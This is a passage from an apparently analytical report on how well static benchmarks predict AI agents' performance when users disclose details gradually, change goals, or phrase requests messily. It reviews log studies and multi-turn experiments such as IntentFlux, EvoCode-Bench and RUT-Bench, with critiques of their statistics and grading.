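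Their data also partly support static tests. Of the 11,579 sessions, 58% had three messages or fewer, and these were more often one-off tasks. A test with a single complete request imitates many of these short sessions fairly well, but not the long ones, in which developers kept refining and debugging. One group of long sessions had a median of 27 messages.

How common goal changes appear to be depends heavily on session length. Suppose, for illustration, that each follow-up message has a 5% chance of changing the goal, independently of the others. A session with three user messages would then have about a 10% chance of containing a change, and one with 27 would have about a 74% chance. Changes can therefore be rare among messages even when most long sessions in the same log contain one.

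The second study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), looks at what went wrong when developers objected. It covers 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 possible breakdowns, then reviewed them against the evidence and kept 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of those and accepted 93%.

In 36.5% of the breakdowns, the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received. In 15.4% the instruction was ambiguous or incomplete, and in 26.9% the cause was unclear from the log. The cause labels are less reliable than the identification of breakdowns, since GPT-5.4 matched the experts on only 72% of causes. The list of causes has no category for a user who changed their mind, so the study doesn't measure how often that happened. The results do suggest that a large share of the breakdowns in coding sessions come from agents mishandling a goal that hasn't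 changed, which a static test could in principle detect.

The two groups' counts also differ widely. In command-line sessions, most of which came from SWE-chat, Tang and colleagues found about 5 breakdowns per 100 user turns. Baumann and colleagues found pushback in about 46 of every 100 Claude Code turns. The figures don't contradict each other, because one breakdown can span several turns and the review in the second study discarded nearly half the candidates. Still, a ninefold difference on overlapping material is a good reason not to rely on either number alone.

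*On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) compares developers' prompts with the intentions they had stated beforehand, which give a clearer starting point for measuring change. In the control group, 37.8% of conversations kept to the stated intention throughout, while in 35.6% more than half of the prompts departed from it. The shift usually came with the second prompt.

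Many of these departures probably did not change the developer's goal. The most common kind, at 45%, was a question about the programming language, perhaps because the developers needed to understand the code they had just received. A developer who asks how a suggested fix works probably still wants the bug fixed. The agent has to answer the question without losing track of the task, which is closer to handling a distraction than adapting to a new goal.

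### Watching people change their minds

Researchers who work from logs have to infer what users wanted, but Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) could watch users and ask them in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. In the first of their three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser while the user watches and steers. Each participant ran three set tasks at the same time and then one of their own, thinking aloud throughout. The researchers sorted the participants' comments into themes by hand.

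At least seven of the 12 participants changed their goal after seeing some or all of the result, allowing for people who did so in more than one way. Five added items to a food order after seeing the menu, three wanted the output in a different format, and another asked for a comparison of several vendors when the main restaurant's website had technical problems.

Seven of 12 is a much higher share than any estimate from the logs, and it doesn't generalize, because the participants worked for one company, had one hour and were given tasks that often caused trouble. The study is more useful for showing why people changed their goals. They learned something from the agent's work, such as what was on the menu, which changed what they wanted. A benchmark that fixes every user message in advance can include a user changing their order, but it can't make the change depend on what the agent has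 found.

Participants also disagreed about what counted as a correct result. One task asked how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The daily price varied, and the three people who noticed each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. In another task, the agent found five of the six recipes that matched the request. The participant noticed the missing one but decided five was "probably good enough".

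Grading against a fixed target would count the five recipes as wrong and accept at most one of the aquarium calculations. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted the criteria to each user's changes. When a user changed the plan after a final answer, the researchers graded the attempts before and after the change separately. This is fairer to the agent, but it requires a person who knows what the user wanted at each point, and it makes scores harder to compare between agents.

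Participants in the two later studies only judged finished work, so these studies add evidence on how people's standards differ but not on how their goals change. In the last study, three of 12 participants disagreed with assumptions the agent had made and would have changed them for their own use. Some of the tasks in this study came from AssistantBench, a benchmark with fixed answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that where several answers were reasonable, the benchmark's answer followed the easiest path through the website. For example, its answer to a comparison of shipping prices was based on a non-residential address, because a residential one required ticking a box.

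### Changes that never reach the log

People also adapt to the software they use, so a log partly reflects what they have learned to ask for. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares the first and last quarters of users' histories with two chatbots. Bing Copilot users narrowed their range of purposes and subjects by roughly 10–30%. In WildChat, users with low or middling activity broadened theirs, and the most active showed no significant change. The Copilot users may have learned which requests work and dropped the rest, but fading curiosity would explain the narrowing equally well. Because the two products show different trends, habits seen in one product may not hold in another.

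Counting goal changes within sessions can miss some of them entirely. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang and colleagues found that developers start new sessions to give the assistant a fresh context while continuing the same task. If a developer changes the plan and opens a new chat to explain it, the count shows two stable goals and no change. SWE-chat also lacks sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, because the developer never commits those logs. If developers sometimes give up because the agent handled a change badly, the collection will contain too few of those changes.

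The level claim depends on both how often goals change and how much a change lowers an agent's success rate, so even a perfect count of changes would not be enough to support it. Suppose that 6.6% of sessions contain a goal change and that an agent's success rate is 20 points lower in those sessions because of it. Its average over all sessions would fall by 1.3 points. If 60% of sessions contained a change, the average would fall by 12 points. Logs can help estimate how often goals change, but measuring the effect on success would require a matched comparison.

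## Experiments that keep the task and change the conversation

The most direct test of the level claim compares a single complete request with a conversation that arrives at the same request over several turns. The weakness of this test is that several things change at once. The conversation has more turns, some details arrive late, and some of what the user said earlier may no longer hold.

### Gradual disclosure

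The basic design comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), in which users never changed their minds. The researchers split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into short pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The 15 models tested scored 39% lower on average than when they received the complete instruction. As a control, the researchers gave the models all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. Scores stayed at 95.1% of their original level, so the rewording did little harm.

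On the tasks taken from BFCL, GPT-4.1 fell from 94.7% to 62.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.8% to 36.3%. The models often guessed at missing details, committed to an answer too early and then built on it. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and found that a model's near-best runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between its near-best and near-worst runs more than doubled. Most of that loss would show up in pass^k but not in pass@k.

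Those models are old now, but later experiments reuse the design, and many of them mix gradual disclosure with goal changes.

### Building a conversation backwards

Tack and colleagues build their false starts backwards from the original task. Applied to a request to exchange a desk lamp for a black dimmable one, the method works like this:

1. GPT 5.1 splits the request into a function (the exchange) and its arguments (the order, the new model, the colour black).
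2. For each planned revision, it invents a wrong value for the user to correct later, such as white.
3. For each planned switch, it invents an earlier request that shares some arguments, such as returning the same lamp.
4. A program spreads these events over the conversation. A wrong value has to come before its correction, and the user can switch only after giving every detail of the current request.
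5. Templates turn each event into a message that contains only what is new, with openings such as "Wait, I need to correct that."
6. The last message completes the original request, and the original checker grades the agent's answer to it.

GPT 5.1 also checks the invented material and rejects a history if, for example, a fact made up for an earlier request would change the final answer. In most of the experiments, this process produces a scripted user.

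In the main test, Tack and colleagues spread two disclosures, two revisions and two function switches over up to seven messages. GPT 5.5's fall on school maths was typical, as all nine models lost between 15 and 22 points there. The table shows how GPT 5.5 did with each kind of event alone and with all of them together.

| Conversation | School maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
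|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complete message | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Gradual disclosure only | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Revisions only | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Function switches only | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Correcting a value barely lowered this model's scores. Function switches lowered them more in maths and database work, perhaps because they make more of the earlier conversation irrelevant. The web search results are harder to explain, since scores fell 19 points with disclosure alone but 8 with all three changes together. Each column has only 50 to 200 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little. The longer conversations also allowed more searches in total, because the limit of 50 applied to each turn.

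### The zeros on software repair

Three of the nine models fell to 0% on the 50 software repairs: GPT 5.1 from 72%, Grok 4.20 from 84% and Mistral Large 3 from 56%. GPT 5.5 lost three repairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost one.

A total collapse alongside such small losses suggests a problem with the set-up, and Tack and colleagues trace the collapse to the limit of 100 tool calls per turn. Agents such as GPT 5.1 ran out of calls before finishing, having spent fewer than 4% of them on running or editing code and the rest on looking through files. GPT 5.1 scored 62% with revisions alone but 0% when the conversation included function switches, which give the agent another job to explore first.

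A company might well impose such a limit, so running out of calls is a real failure. But it differs from pursuing an old goal, and a higher limit might have prevented it. Tack and colleagues raised the limit to 200 for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which hit it more readily. DeepSeek therefore had twice GPT 5.1's call limit when its score stayed at 76%.

### Separating a change from ordinary talk

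Tack and colleagues used maths tasks to test whether GPT 5.1 does worse in longer conversations regardless of what the user says. It scored 87.0% after four turns that included one disclosure, one revision and one switch. When the user also repeated earlier messages, bringing the conversation to seven turns, it scored 87.5%. It scored 82.0% when the seven turns included six of these events. Repetition therefore did not lower the score and the further changes probably did, although a difference of 5.5 points on 200 tasks could be due to chance.

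A larger test separates more of the ingredients. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, took 414 tasks that Laban and colleagues had already cut into pieces. In one example, a chef buys 4 bags of onions and the model has to work out the cost. After the user has mentioned the 4 bags, the conversation continues in one of four ways:

- The user goes on to the next detail.
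- The user asks two neutral questions about the number of bags.
- The user suggests 2 bags instead and then confirms the change.
- The user suggests 2 bags instead and then rejects the change.

The remaining details follow in every version. The table gives average scores for eight models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

| Condition | BFCL tasks | School maths | All 414 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
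| One complete message | 94.8% | 93.6% | 91.7% |
| Gradual disclosure | 45.6% | 64.1% | 55.4% |
| The same, with neutral questions | 41.5% | 62.0% | 51.0% |
| The same, with an accepted change | 41.8% | 57.3% | 49.9% |
| The same, with a rejected change | 40.9% | 53.0% | 47.4% |

The changed tasks were about as easy as the originals when the user stated them outright (90.9%). Scores were 42 points lower in a conversation with an accepted change than with a complete message. Late details account for 36 of those points, neutral talk for another 4, and the change itself for about 1. The change adds nearly 5 points to the gap in maths and none on the BFCL tasks.

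Rejected changes did more harm than accepted ones, even though they left the goal as it was. The harm also accumulated over repeated rejections. In tests on four models, four rejected suggestions in a row lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, while four neutral exchanges lowered it by 8.1. In this report's terms, a suggestion that the user never adopts is closer to a distraction than to a goal change, but it does much more harm than an unrelated question because it competes directly with the real instruction.

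Disclosure alone lowered GPT 5.5's maths score by only 3 points in Tack and colleagues' test, but it lowered the scores of Chen and colleagues' models by 29 points on average. Chen and colleagues' conversations begin with a vaguer request and reveal everything else one piece at a time. That may not fully explain the gap, because Laban and colleagues found that splitting a task into just two pieces was enough to disrupt GPT-4o's performance. The choice of models may also account for some of the gap.

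Chen and colleagues also put the whole exchange into a single message, which gave the complete task, then the suggested change, then the user's decision. Models scored 85.1% when the user accepted the change, about 6 points less than when the message stated only the revised task. A static benchmark could include such corrections with almost no extra effort.

### IntentFlux: goals that users add, replace and withdraw

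Gradual disclosure does so much damage that a test of changing goals needs outdated information that can actually lead an agent to the wrong answer. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built IntentFlux for this purpose. They treat a request as a set of goals, *G*, which the user can edit in three ways:

- Adding *g* gives *G* ∪ {*g*}.
- Deleting *g* gives *G* \ {*g*}.
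- Replacing *g* with *g′* gives (*G* \ {*g*}) ∪ {*g′*}.

In the lamp episode, the customer adds the Friday limit and later withdraws it, and replaces the return with an exchange. The Friday limit is a "decoy", a constraint that the user introduces and later withdraws. Zhang and colleagues keep a decoy only if an agent that still obeyed it would get a different grade.

The main measure is the share of tasks that earn full credit when the user states the final goal outright, minus the share that earn it after a conversation full of edits. The experiment tested eight models on 125 tasks at three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the smallest gap was 34.4 percentage points, for GLM 5.2 (95% interval 26.4 to 43.2), and the largest was 44.8 points, for Qwen3.6 Plus (36.0 to 53.6). Even at the easiest level, every model had a gap of at least 19.2 points, and every interval lay above zero.

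The gap is even wider without the 42 tasks, out of 125, in which the model writes a caption or a summary. Gemini 3.5 Flash earned full credit on none of these, with or without edits. On the other 83 tasks, it fell from 79 correct to 33 at the hardest level.

These conversations are much longer than most of those in WildChat. In a larger set of 627 tasks, the easiest level averaged 13 turns and the hardest 37. To check whether length explained the lower scores, Zhang and colleagues wrote a control with as many turns as the edited conversation, in which the user states the final goal in the first message and then only confirms that nothing has changed. Qwen3.5-122B's average score, including partial credit, was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for the control and 0.469 for the edited conversation.

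Length alone therefore has little effect. But the control gives the agent every detail at the start, while the edited conversation both changes the goal and supplies details late, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of goal changes from that of gradual disclosure. Given what Chen and colleagues found, late details may account for a good part of the 0.265 difference.

Maths was an exception. Of 21 maths problems, Qwen3.5-122B solved 20 from a single message, 14 in the control and 14 in the edited conversation. The extra talk accounted for the whole drop, apparently because the model settled on an answer too early. With only 21 problems, though, the matching scores in Zhang and colleagues' test could easily be a coincidence. Two results suggest that talk did not also cause the maths losses in Tack and colleagues' test. Repeated messages did not lower GPT 5.1's score in their control,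 and on the larger set of 103 maths problems that Chen and colleagues used, a change lowered scores more than neutral questions did.

### Three scores for one model

Zhang and colleagues report three average scores for Qwen3.5-122B on edited versions of the same 125 tasks: 0.240, 0.367 and 0.469. The first two are closer if we count only tasks with full credit, since the model solved 30 in the run that scored 0.240 and 33 in the run that scored 0.367. In the first run, the average equals the share of tasks with full credit, which isn't true of any other model in that comparison. The captions and summaries, which normally earn partial credit, seem to have added nothing to that score.

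Missing partial credit can't explain the 0.469, which comes from the test with the length control. The scores for each type of task imply that the model solved 50 tasks in that test. It also did better there without edits, solving 80 tasks from a single message against 74 in the main comparison. Zhang and colleagues mention separate re-runs and evaluation protocols but don't explain this difference, and they don't say how heavily they edited the conversations in the length test. Scores are therefore safer to compare within one test than across tests.

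### BFCL tasks under changing requests

IntentFlux includes 21 BFCL tasks, graded with BFCL's own argument matching. Qwen3.5-122B solved 20 of them from a single message, 20 in the length control and 14 in the edited conversation. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 6, 9 and 7 of the 21 at the three levels of difficulty. So a model that scores nearly perfectly on these static tasks can fail about a third of them when the same request develops over a conversation. A common error was putting the new value in the wrong argument.

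Another result seems to contradict this. On a larger set of 105 BFCL tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score rose from 0.657 to 0.705 as the number of outdated goals grew, and Zhang and colleagues describe BFCL as improving under these conditions. But the gain is only 5 tasks, which is well within chance. It also compares lightly edited conversations with heavily edited ones, since the larger set has no score for unedited requests. The two results are consistent if the first few edits lower BFCL scores and further edits hardly lower them at all.

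The averages from Chen and colleagues suggest a reason. On their 104 BFCL tasks, gradual disclosure lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 45.6%, and an accepted change lowered accuracy no more than neutral questions did. If the same holds in IntentFlux, these tasks are hard mainly because the agent must assemble a call from scattered details, and outdated goals add little difficulty.

The 45.6% may exaggerate the problem. Chen and colleagues grade only the final response, but many of the tasks require several calls. In one, the user wants the total area of three triangular gardens. An agent could reasonably calculate the first two areas as the user mentions them, then call the function only for the third at the end. The checker would fail that agent. In IntentFlux, the user closes by asking for the final answer, which makes this misunderstanding less likely.

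Training results also suggest many of these failures come more from habit than from lack of ability. After one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on conversations built from 447 other tasks, Gemma-4-26B rose from 40.4% to 84.6% on the gradually disclosed BFCL tasks. It rose only to 65.4% on tasks with an accepted change. A training method that Chen and colleagues designed for such decisions brought that figure to 83.7%.

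### Losing track of the goal, or failing to act on it

An agent can fail after a goal change because it no longer knows what the user wants, or because it knows and still gets the work wrong. To tell these apart, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current goal after each message in the maths conversations, and another model judged its answers. GPT 5.1 was right 98% of the time with two disclosures, 96% with two revisions and 82% with two function switches. It solved 87.0% of the problems with two switches, so in some cases either it solved the problem despite misstating the goal or the judge was too strict.

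Telling the agent the current goal is a stronger test. If the agent has only lost track of it, a reminder should restore its score to the single-message level. Three of the experiments included this reminder and left the old conversation in place.

| Experiment | Without reminder | With the full goal restated | One complete message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues: GPT-4o, gradual disclosure | 59.1% | 76.6% | 93.0% |
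| Tack and colleagues: GPT 5.5, function switches in database work | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues: Qwen3.5-122B, edited goals | 0.367 | 0.549 | 0.778 |

The reminder recovered about half of the loss in the first experiment, two thirds in the second and 44% in the third. The third figure is uncertain because of the conflicting scores, and it falls to about a quarter if we take 0.469 as the starting point. Part of the loss remained each time, even though the agent had just read exactly what the user wanted. Old requests, half-finished answers and conclusions drawn from outdated details were still in the conversation and could mislead the agent.

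*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) emphasizes understanding what the user wants. It adds a second model that rewrites the user's messages as one explicit instruction, and this considerably reduced the loss from gradual disclosure. The reminder tests only partly support this view, since understanding the goal perfectly wasn't enough.

A real agent isn't given the true goal and has to infer it. Zhang and colleagues built StateForge, in which a tracking model updates a list of current goals after each message. It removes whatever the user has replaced or withdrawn, along with any conclusions that depended on it, and gives the list to the agent. StateForge raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 0.367 to 0.467, a gain of 0.100 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.171). Two systems that only shorten the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392, perhaps because a summary can keep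 both the old value and the new one without showing which still applies.

StateForge's careful goal tracking may not explain the improvement, though. In a re-run with equal numbers of model calls and tokens, StateForge scored 0.428 and a plain recap scored 0.441, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Supplying the true goal gave a score of 0.551, so better tracking would still help.

Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that models solved under gradual disclosure but failed once the user had suggested a change. When the change was rejected, 60% of the failed answers contained the rejected value, and when it was accepted, 31% contained the old value. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, kept calculating a car payment at 20% of a salary after the user had approved 21%. These shares may be too high, because the check also counted answers that mentioned the value only in an explanation. *Beyond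 Oracle Communication* (2026) defines a stricter measure, staleness, as the share of failed final submissions that the grader would have accepted under the user's previous goal.

No static benchmark can produce such a figure, which is good evidence for the diagnosis claim.

### Agents that have already started work

In most of these tests the agent's earlier replies are only text, but an agent with tools may have filled in a form or edited a file before the user's goal changes.

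Zhang and colleagues again tested Qwen3.5-122B, this time in a live environment with 100 tasks such as deliveries and travel bookings. The agent earned partial credit for each requirement it met. Its average score fell from 0.697 with a stable goal to 0.594 with edits (difference 0.103, 95% interval 0.026 to 0.180). It fully completed 19 tasks in each condition, so a benchmark that reported only end success would have found no effect.

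The usual way of ending the conversation, in which the simulated user sums up the final goal, would also have hidden the effect of the changing goal. With that summary, the partial-credit score was 0.720, slightly above the score with a stable goal. Test writers therefore have to make sure the simulated user doesn't give away the answer at the end. The result also suggests a simple remedy for real customers, who can restate what they want before the agent commits to anything.

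InterruptBench, the web-browsing test by Zou and colleagues, introduces the change after the agent has taken about 60% of the steps it needed for the first request. In one map task, the user supplies a different starting point after the agent has begun comparing walking and driving times to a university. An unsuccessful agent acknowledges the message but leaves the old address in the "From" field, so it reports times for the wrong route. A successful agent edits the field and recalculates.

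Agents that recovered mostly did so within about ten actions. As noted earlier, the baseline in this test can't show how much an interruption reduces success, but comparing the interrupted runs gives some indication. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 91 of the 165 tasks after one addition and 89 after one revision, but only 69 after three interruptions of mixed kinds. By the end of each conversation the user should have given the same complete request, so the drop suggests that further changes reduce success, although the opening requests and the timing also differed.

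Even these interruptions are mild, because Zou and colleagues wrote them so that the agent's progress stays valid. The test therefore never requires the agent to reverse an action such as a payment.

A coding experiment tested the opposite case, in which the agent knows about every change to the request before it starts. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described each of five real software changes in several ways, such as directly, in two parts, or with an early instruction that the user later replaces or cancels. Agents succeeded in 78.8% of runs with the direct description and 78.7% with the alternatives. On average, then, changes of mind made almost no difference to the success rate when the agent read the whole discussion before editing the code.

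Wu and colleagues put more weight on another figure. Of 100 cases in which an agent succeeded with the direct description, 35 included at least one failure on four equivalent histories. But agents' results vary between runs, and an agent that failed 10% of its runs at random would fail at least once in four attempts 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). The 35 cases therefore show sensitivity to the history only if agents fail less than about 10% of the time when they repeat the direct description.

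### Grading after every turn

The conversation tests described so far grade the agent at the end. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grades it after every round. Each of the 26 programming tasks has 5 to 15 rounds, and the agent keeps building on its own code. After each round, automatic tests check the new requirement and every earlier one that still applies. *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt*, a blog post about the benchmark, describes a task in which the agent builds a tool that runs several jobs. In round 1, the other jobs have to continue when one fails. In round 5, the user wants a failure to stop all jobs by default, with an option to restore the old behaviour, so the tests for round 1 are changed to match.

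Shen and colleagues compare agents' single-round and multi-round scores. For the single-round score, the agent starts each round from correct code that the benchmark supplies. For the multi-round score, it builds on its own code and its run ends at the first failure, but a round counts as passed if any of four attempts gets through it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.7% on single rounds and 54.0% over multiple rounds, and for most agents the gap was between 22 and 40 points.

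Shen and colleagues attribute much of this gap to problems that build up in the agent's code, but ending the run at the first failure would create a gap even without those problems. If an agent had an 80% chance of passing each round, regardless of its earlier work, it would pass round 5 in only 33% of attempts (0.8⁵) and round 10 in 11%. The four attempts partly offset this effect, but the fall in the average pass rate, from 46.7% in round 1 to 7.7% in round 10, is hard to interpret on its own.

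In early rounds, agents passed 43.2% of those that extended the program, 31.9% of those that corrected something and 25.0% of those that conflicted with an earlier requirement. Reversing an earlier decision therefore seems harder than adding to it. But in 87–90% of failed rounds, the main fault was that the agent had missed a current requirement, and leftovers from an abandoned requirement were a secondary problem.

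Grading every round also shows when agents fail. The weakest group had 57.4% of its failures in the first fifth of the rounds, compared with 14.4% for the strongest. A weak agent may thus fail before the user has changed anything, and a single grade at the end would not distinguish it from an agent that coped until round 9.

### Whether models change places

The eight models in IntentFlux changed places when the goals changed, as the numbers of tasks with full credit show.

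| Model | Goal stated outright | Light edits | Medium edits | Heavy edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 80 | 56 | 39 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79 | 48 | 40 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76 | 47 | 33 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74 | 43 | 30 | 23 |
| HY3 | 74 | 41 | 38 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 74 | 36 | 30 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73 | 46 | 47 | 25 |
| GLM 5.2 | 72 | 46 | 38 | 29 |

Qwen3.6 Plus drops from first place to seventh, while GLM 5.2 rises from last to joint second. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is about −0.06, so the static ranking doesn't predict the ranking under heavy edits.

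This is weaker support for the ranking claim than it appears, because the static scores are too close to establish an order. With 125 tasks, the difference between two models that score around 60% has a standard error of about 8 tasks if we treat their results as independent, and that is also the gap between first and last place. Under heavy edits, the gap is 10 tasks, with a standard error of between 6 and 7. Since both orders are nearly random, we would expect them to disagree.

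The results better fit the weaker claim that models with similar static scores can differ once goals change. Under medium edits, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 47 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 30, although they were one task apart on the static version. On Tack and colleagues' database queries, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 76% on single messages and 53% after changes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75% and 72%. Both pairs are among the most extreme in their tables, so the true differences are probably smaller.

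EvoCode-Bench covers agents with a wider range of ability, and their ranking is mostly the same on single-round and multi-round scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest single-round score, at 78.9%, but came third over multiple rounds, at 44.0%. Shen and colleagues emphasise this change, but Opus 4.6's single-round lead over Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 5 rounds out of 227. Across all 13 agents, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.90. It rises to 0.97 without MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which did unusually badly on single rounds. Single-round scores were therefore a reliable way to tell a strong coding agent from a weak one, but not to choose between the top three.

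### The user's final wish

All these experiments vary what the user asks for earlier in the conversation but fix the final goals in advance. Tack and colleagues choose the final request before they write anything else, and Zhang and colleagues know the final set of goals before the conversation starts. Even EvoCode-Bench, which changes the target every round, uses rounds that were all written in advance. This makes the grading reliable, but it means that the agent's work can't influence what the user ends up wanting.

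The people who added dishes to an order after Magentic-UI showed them the menu would probably have ordered differently if the agent had found a different restaurant. No answer written beforehand would have been right for both restaurants.

*DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, includes some users who change their request only if the results give them a reason to. For example, a user may relax a preference when too few items match. The change then depends on what the user sees, but the condition and the alternative request are still scripted.

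## Experiments that rewrite requests in the manner of real users

While the experiments so far changed what the user asks for, other tests keep the user's aim and change how they express it, because real people leave things out, ramble and ask for options that don't exist. Test prompts tend to be much tidier. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2026) criticizes them for often including the API's name, which few customers would know.

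### How RUT-Bench builds and grades a task

For RUT-Bench, Yang and colleagues took requests from three existing tool-use datasets and kept those that depend on live records, such as cancelling an order. A language model then wrote simulated services in Python, with records and tools to read or change them. The benchmark has 59 services in fields such as healthcare, finance and online retail, and 234 tasks that need about six tool calls on average.

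Each task has a reference solution, and an agent passes only if it meets three conditions:

1. It calls every essential tool in the reference solution.
2. It calls them in a permitted order, for example checking that a room is free before booking it.
3. It leaves the records in the required final state.

For each of the 234 tasks in RUT-Bench, a model wrote an ideal dialogue with one to three user messages. It then rewrote the dialogue six times, once for each kind of difficult behaviour that Yang and colleagues had looked for in WildChat. The seven versions of each dialogue make 1,638 tests in total. The model was instructed to change only the user's wording, so the number of messages, the reference solution and the final state stay the same, and the benchmark compares clean and messy versions of the same requests.

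Suppose the task is to exchange the desk lamp for a black dimmable one, and the agent has to find the order, check the stock and file the exchange. Under these rules, the seven versions might look like this (the messages are invented):

| Version | What the customer writes |
|---|---|
| Ideal | "Please exchange the desk lamp from my May order for the dimmable one in black." |
| Missing details | "I'd like to swap the lamp for the other one." |
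| Information overload | The ideal request, in the middle of a long story about repainting the study |
| Invented option | The ideal request, plus "and turn on silent delivery", which the shop doesn't offer |
| Side goal | "Which floor lamps do you have? Anyway, please exchange the desk lamp…" |
| Contradictory constraints | The ideal request, plus "It has to arrive by Friday, but don't send it before Saturday" |
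| Impatience | "How hard can this be? Swap the May lamp for the black dimmable one. Now." |

An agent passes all seven in the same way, by finding the order, checking the stock and filing the exchange.

### Results for 19 models

GPT-5.4 had the highest average score across all seven versions, 37.3%. Yang and colleagues divide the models into three groups, and the table shows average success rates for each.

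| Version | 5 proprietary models | 7 open models | 7 lightweight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 42.9% | 36.4% | 16.4% |
| Side goals | 39.3% | 31.0% | 12.6% |
| Impatience | 38.1% | 31.6% | 12.6% |
| Information overload | 35.9% | 28.6% | 12.0% |
| Contradictory constraints | 33.7% | 29.1% | 11.6% |
| Invented options | 31.8% | 26.5% | 11.3% |
| Missing details | 23.5% | 17.8% | 7.3% |

Missing details cut the proprietary models' success rate by 19.4 percentage points (45.2% in relative terms), and side goals cut it by 3.6 points (8.4%).

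The comparison between groups depends on whether losses are measured in relative or absolute terms. Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger models cope better with difficult users, and the relative losses support this. When requests lacked details, the lightweight models lost 55.8% of their successes. But that was a drop of only 9.2 points, less than half the proprietary models' drop, because the lightweight models had so few successes to begin with.

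Difficult users also explain only part of RUT-Bench's low scores. GPT-5.4 solved only 44.0% of the tasks for ideal users, who were neither vague nor rude, and its average over all seven versions is less than 7 points lower.

The strict grading may explain some of the failures with ideal users. When a model classified the failed runs of four agents, its most common label was "incorrect tool sequence". This label covers agents that changed a record without first looking it up, which is a real fault. According to the classifier's instructions, it also covers agents that used an equivalent lookup tool that the grader doesn't accept. An agent could therefore file the right exchange and still fail, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to how many customers would be satisfied. The drops in score between versions are more informative, since the same grader judged both versions.

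### Side goals and changed goals

RUT-Bench calls the side-goal version "goal switching", but it tests distraction, so the 8.4% loss doesn't show whether models can drop an outdated goal. Even as a test of distraction, it is lenient, because the grader checks only the original task. An agent that completes that task passes whether it answers the question about floor lamps or ignores it. The side goals are also unrelated to the main request, unlike the rejected suggestions in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which were more harmful.

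### When the agent asks a question

The 45.2% loss has a different problem, because Yang and colleagues write all the user's messages in advance and describe no way to answer the agent's questions. If a customer asks to swap a lamp for "the other one" and the shop sells three others, a good agent asks which one. In this experiment, the agent would then get the next scripted message, or the conversation would end if there were none left.

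The dialogues average 1.69 user messages and none has more than three, so between 31% and 66% of them must have no follow-up to the user's first message.

Yang and colleagues had another model check that the agent could infer every necessary value from the current message or the earlier conversation. If this check always worked, the agent would seldom need to ask the user anything. But the instructions for the rewriting model are looser, because they allow details that the agent can recover only "through clarification". When the user can't clarify, the agent has to guess those details or fail.

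Some of the drop in scores when details are missing therefore probably comes from penalising sensible questions. Yang and colleagues view the same behaviour less favourably, saying that models stop too early and rely on the user to clarify when they could work out the answer themselves. Both descriptions may be right for different tasks, but the published results don't separate them. Nor can the error classifier, because it labels a run "premature termination" if the agent changed no records, whether it gave up or asked a good question. The benchmark's reliability judge is instructed to score asking when necessary, but Yang and colleagues report only the scores for honesty and for disciplined use of tools.

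The contradictory requests may be even less fair. The rewriting instructions say that contradictory constraints should "require clarification or scoping instead of blind execution", yet the reference solution is still the original one. In the lamp example, an agent fails if it points out the conflict between Friday and Saturday and waits for a decision, but passes if it just files the exchange. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 33.0% of its successes on these requests and only 2.1% on requests with side goals. Yang and colleagues call the Claude models "particularly fragile" when constraints conflict, but models that were unusually careful to ask would produce the same result.

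Other tests let the user reply. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* includes simulated users who write incomplete messages but eventually supply everything the agent needs. *Drift-Bench* (2026) gives agents faulty requests from simulated users who have different personalities and can answer questions. Agents still did substantially worse with faulty requests in both tests, so RUT-Bench's silent user is unlikely to explain the whole drop in performance there. In *Drift-Bench*, how much a clarifying question helped depended on the user's personality and the kind of fault.

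### The order of the models

RUT-Bench is better evidence for the claim about model rankings than for the claim about score levels, because its 19 models differ widely in ability and all face the same tasks and grader. The rank correlation between the models' scores with ideal users and their average scores over the six rewrites is 0.98. Including the weakest models makes a high correlation easier to reach, but it is still 0.93 among the 12 best. A developer who chose a model using only its scores with ideal users would also have chosen well for the rewritten requests.

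This is strong evidence that static rankings still have some use when requests are messily worded. It is weaker evidence about goal changes, because none of the rewritten requests contain one.

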